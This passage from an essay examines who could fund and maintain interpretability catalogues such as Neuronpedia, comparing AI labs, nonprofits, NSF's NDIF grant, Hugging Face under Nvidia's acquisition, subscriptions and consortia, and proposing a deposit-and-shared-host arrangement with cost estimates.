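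Anthropic supports Neuronpedia and, with its fellows, supplies more than half of the featured releases, which raises a question about the site's independence. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has influenced what the site shows. But if its contribution is large, a change in Anthropic's plans could deprive Neuronpedia of a funder and its main source of new material at the same time.

Philanthropists could afford a catalogue of this size. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Neuronpedia's 2024 funding request is 0.025% of the 2026 figure.

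Finding a grant for upkeep is harder. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a call in which the foundation Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. The foundation wanted new methods for detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models, so a proposal to keep an existing catalogue online would have had little chance.

However, at least one funder has paid for maintenance. According to Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026), the Long-Term Future Fund gave $90,000 to the main maintainer of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability. The grant was also for "large changes to the code base", so applicants seeking money for maintenance may do better if they offer something new as well.

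### What Neuronpedia's open release protects

In early 2025 Lin's team paused most new development for about two months to prepare Neuronpedia for release. On 31 March it published the code and more than 4 terabytes of data. According to Lin, the data included over 60 million features and similar objects, more than 50 million explanations, and over 3 billion activations. Anyone can run a copy on their own computers, publicly or privately, and replace one part, such as the server that runs the models, without rebuilding the others.

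The release removes some of the risks that Ember's users faced. The files contain both the features and their explanations, and the licence lets anyone republish them. If Neuronpedia started charging for the 2025 data, it would have to compete with free copies.

It doesn't provide staff, however. Lin wrote that the biggest risk was outsiders finding the code too poorly documented or organized to use, and he expected his team to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations for a while. A volunteer who took over after a sudden closure would have the code but might need months to learn how it worked.

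It also doesn't pay for servers. Neuronpedia provides the storage for the public copy of the data. If the team stopped paying for that storage, the data would survive only in copies people had already downloaded. A copy from March 2025 would lack at least 29 of the 40 models that the site listed in October 2026.

The other gap is that a copy elsewhere wouldn't repair links to neuronpedia.org, where each feature page has its own address that researchers can cite. The rebuilt catalogues don't repair links to Microscope either.

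A second complete copy would fix the storage problem for about $1,500 a year, or 0.6% of Lin's 2024 budget. This estimate assumes $25 per terabyte a month, a plausible price for commercial storage, and the data had grown to more than 5 terabytes by October 2026. A university library could store the copy without understanding anything about SAEs.

### Universities and public grants

Universities last longer than most companies, and academics have no product to protect. But a university project usually lasts only as long as its grant, and academic careers depend more on new findings than on maintaining old ones.

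The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the main American example of publicly funded infrastructure for interpretability. In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University, where the computer scientist David Bau leads the project. According to NSF, large language models often have more than 100 billion parameters, which makes them too large for most academics to run themselves. NDIF runs open models on a publicly funded cluster in Illinois and lets researchers examine and change the models' internal computations remotely.

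The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's copy of the federal record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF raised its commitment from $1,609,400 at the start to $6,191,643 by August 2025. It appears to be releasing the $9 million in instalments, with about $2.8 million still to come as of that month.

NSF's $9 million over four years is about $2.25 million a year, nine times what Lin asked for. But it pays for a computing service, a software library and a training programme, not a permanent catalogue. NDIF could help researchers produce entries and test old ones, but it would need a new mandate to maintain them. Araport similarly had no mandate for TAIR's curation. Neuronpedia announced a collaboration with NDIF in January 2026, so the two may be able to share some of the work.

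The end date is the larger worry. NSF may well renew NDIF in 2028, especially if many scientists have come to depend on it, but NSF stopped funding TAIR despite its heavy use. FlyBase's case shows that a catalogue independent of companies can still lose government funding.

### Hugging Face as a host

File hosts already hold much of what is left of older catalogues, although they don't curate anything. Goodfire's SAEs, Devkar's rebuilt Microscope and the CLIP dataset are all on Hugging Face.

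On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the deal should close in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic channel for distributing AI.

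Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting rival chips and cloud providers, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clem Delangue, spoke of running an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face*.

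Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep these promises. In *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, Stanciuc (2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue of $150 million and says the platform's neutrality is a big reason 18 million developers use it. If many of them left, Nvidia would lose much of what it had paid for.

Still, plans can change quickly. Delangue has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, and in 2025 he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). About a year later he agreed to sell Nvidia the whole company.

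Most of the public argument about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has been about competition. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a worry that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. That worry hardly matters for an old catalogue, because a table of neuron labels works equally well on any computer.

A catalogue's owner would care more about whether storage stays free, how long Hugging Face keeps files that nobody downloads, and whether old addresses keep working. Huang made no commitment on any of these. The site hosts more than three million models and 500,000 datasets. A rule that deleted files after five years without a download would not break any of his promises. Nvidia has shown no sign of planning such a rule, and it could easily afford the storage. But if files were deleted, an old catalogue would be among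 the first, so it would be unwise to leave the only copy there.

### Whether users could pay

A catalogue that costs $250,000 a year and is funded by subscriptions, as TAIR is, would need 50 institutions paying $5,000 each or 250 paying $1,000. It would need about 80 if each paid about $3,000, the average for TAIR's institutions in 2015.

It is hard to see who would pay to maintain an interpretability catalogue. The releases on Neuronpedia's home page come from ten identifiable organizations, including AI companies, university groups and small nonprofits, and from individual researchers. The site must have many more users than that, but the contributors have the most obvious reason to pay.

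A more generous estimate counts NDIF's training partners, a network of 63 universities and colleges, as the potential subscribers. Reaching 50 subscribers would mean signing up 79% of them. TAIR signed up only 46% of its heaviest institutional users in the first two years. At that rate, 29 of the 63 would subscribe and pay $145,000 in total. Even this is probably too optimistic, because what the network's members share is an interest in technology that serves the public, and many of them may do no interpretability research.

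Another possibility is to charge the ten contributors $25,000 each. The expense would be negligible for Anthropic or Google, but it might be significant for a university group or a nonprofit such as EleutherAI.

Neuronpedia's open licence makes charging fees even harder, because an unhappy subscriber could set up a copy, which a TAIR subscriber could not. The site could charge for services such as time on a large model, which copying the site wouldn't make cheaper, but that is what Ember sold. In any case, Lin wanted hosting to be free for all interpretability researchers, and in January 2025 Neuronpedia said it had no plans to make money.

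### A consortium, and how the candidates compare

Ten organizations are too few for a subscription system but a good number for a consortium. Some already cooperate; for example, Neuronpedia credits its tool for tracing a model's reasoning to several organizations.

The members would have to accept unequal shares of the funding, because the companies have far more money than the other members. They would also have to prevent the largest payer from controlling the catalogue. UniProt, which has three main funders, offers a model. A consortium of competing AI companies would be less stable, since any of them could decide that its money was helping a rival.

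The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above, and several depend on a single example.

| Maintainer | Reason to keep an old catalogue | Staying power | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Strong only while the model is current | Plenty of money, but interests change | Poor for its own models |
| Interpretability company | Depends on what customers want | Poor in the case of Ember | Better, though it may withhold features for commercial reasons |
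| Nonprofit | Strong, since the catalogue is its purpose | Depends on renewed grants and a few people | Good, unless one laboratory pays for much of it |
| University with a public grant | Moderate, since careers depend on new research | The university lasts, but the project may not | Good towards companies, weaker towards the government |
| File host | Weak, but the files cost it little | Good, with no promise about old files | Depends on the owner |
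| Consortium | Moderate, since members may leave payment to others | Good if several members pay substantial shares | Good if no member dominates |

### Dividing the work

Each candidate has a serious weakness, so it may be best to give each the part of the job that suits it. The publisher would deposit the data, a shared body would host them, and funders would pay for an orderly closure. Parts of this arrangement already exist. Lin has invited researchers to add their exported data to a common collection, and the University of California's contract with TAIR gave the university the right to a full copy at the end. Nobody discussed here has proposed the whole arrangement, which is an inference from these cases.

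The main attraction of a deposit is that it doesn't depend on anyone staying interested for decades. Depositing the weights, labels and settings is easiest on the day the publisher releases them, when it still has them all and remembers what the layer names mean. If the publisher waits, some of this material may be lost, as may have happened to Ember's labels.

A shared host can maintain many frozen catalogues with little staff time. Suppose it stores two copies of 5 terabytes of data for $3,000 a year and uses a tenth of the time of an employee who costs $100,000 a year. The total is $13,000 a year, about a twentieth of Neuronpedia's 2024 request, and another small catalogue would add little to it.

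Closing a catalogue is a one-off job with a clear end, which fits the way foundations and research agencies give money. Lin's team took two months to prepare its release, and the same amount of work would cost about $42,000 at the rate of his 2024 budget. That is 17% of a one-year grant, a lot for a funder to add. But Neuronpedia is a complicated service, and exporting a set of static pages might take only a few days. A funder could also reserve the money at the start, so that it would still be available if the team ran out of other funds.

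The shared host would need $13,000 every year, and no one would be obliged to pay it. One donor could solve this public-good problem with an endowment of $325,000, which would produce that income at a return of 4%. A live service on Neuronpedia's 2024 budget would need an endowment of more than $6 million, so the arrangement makes most sense for frozen catalogues.

The plan's weakest step is the first, which depends on publishers choosing to deposit their data. Funders can require a deposit as a condition of a grant, and journals can require one before publishing a paper. Neither has much influence over Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which together account for seven of Neuronpedia's nine featured releases and can pay for and publish their own research. Both have shared a good deal so far because they want others to use it, but they are unlikely to deposit the weights of closed models. Without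 the weights, a shared host could preserve the catalogue's pages, but readers would need the laboratory's permission to check whether they were accurate.
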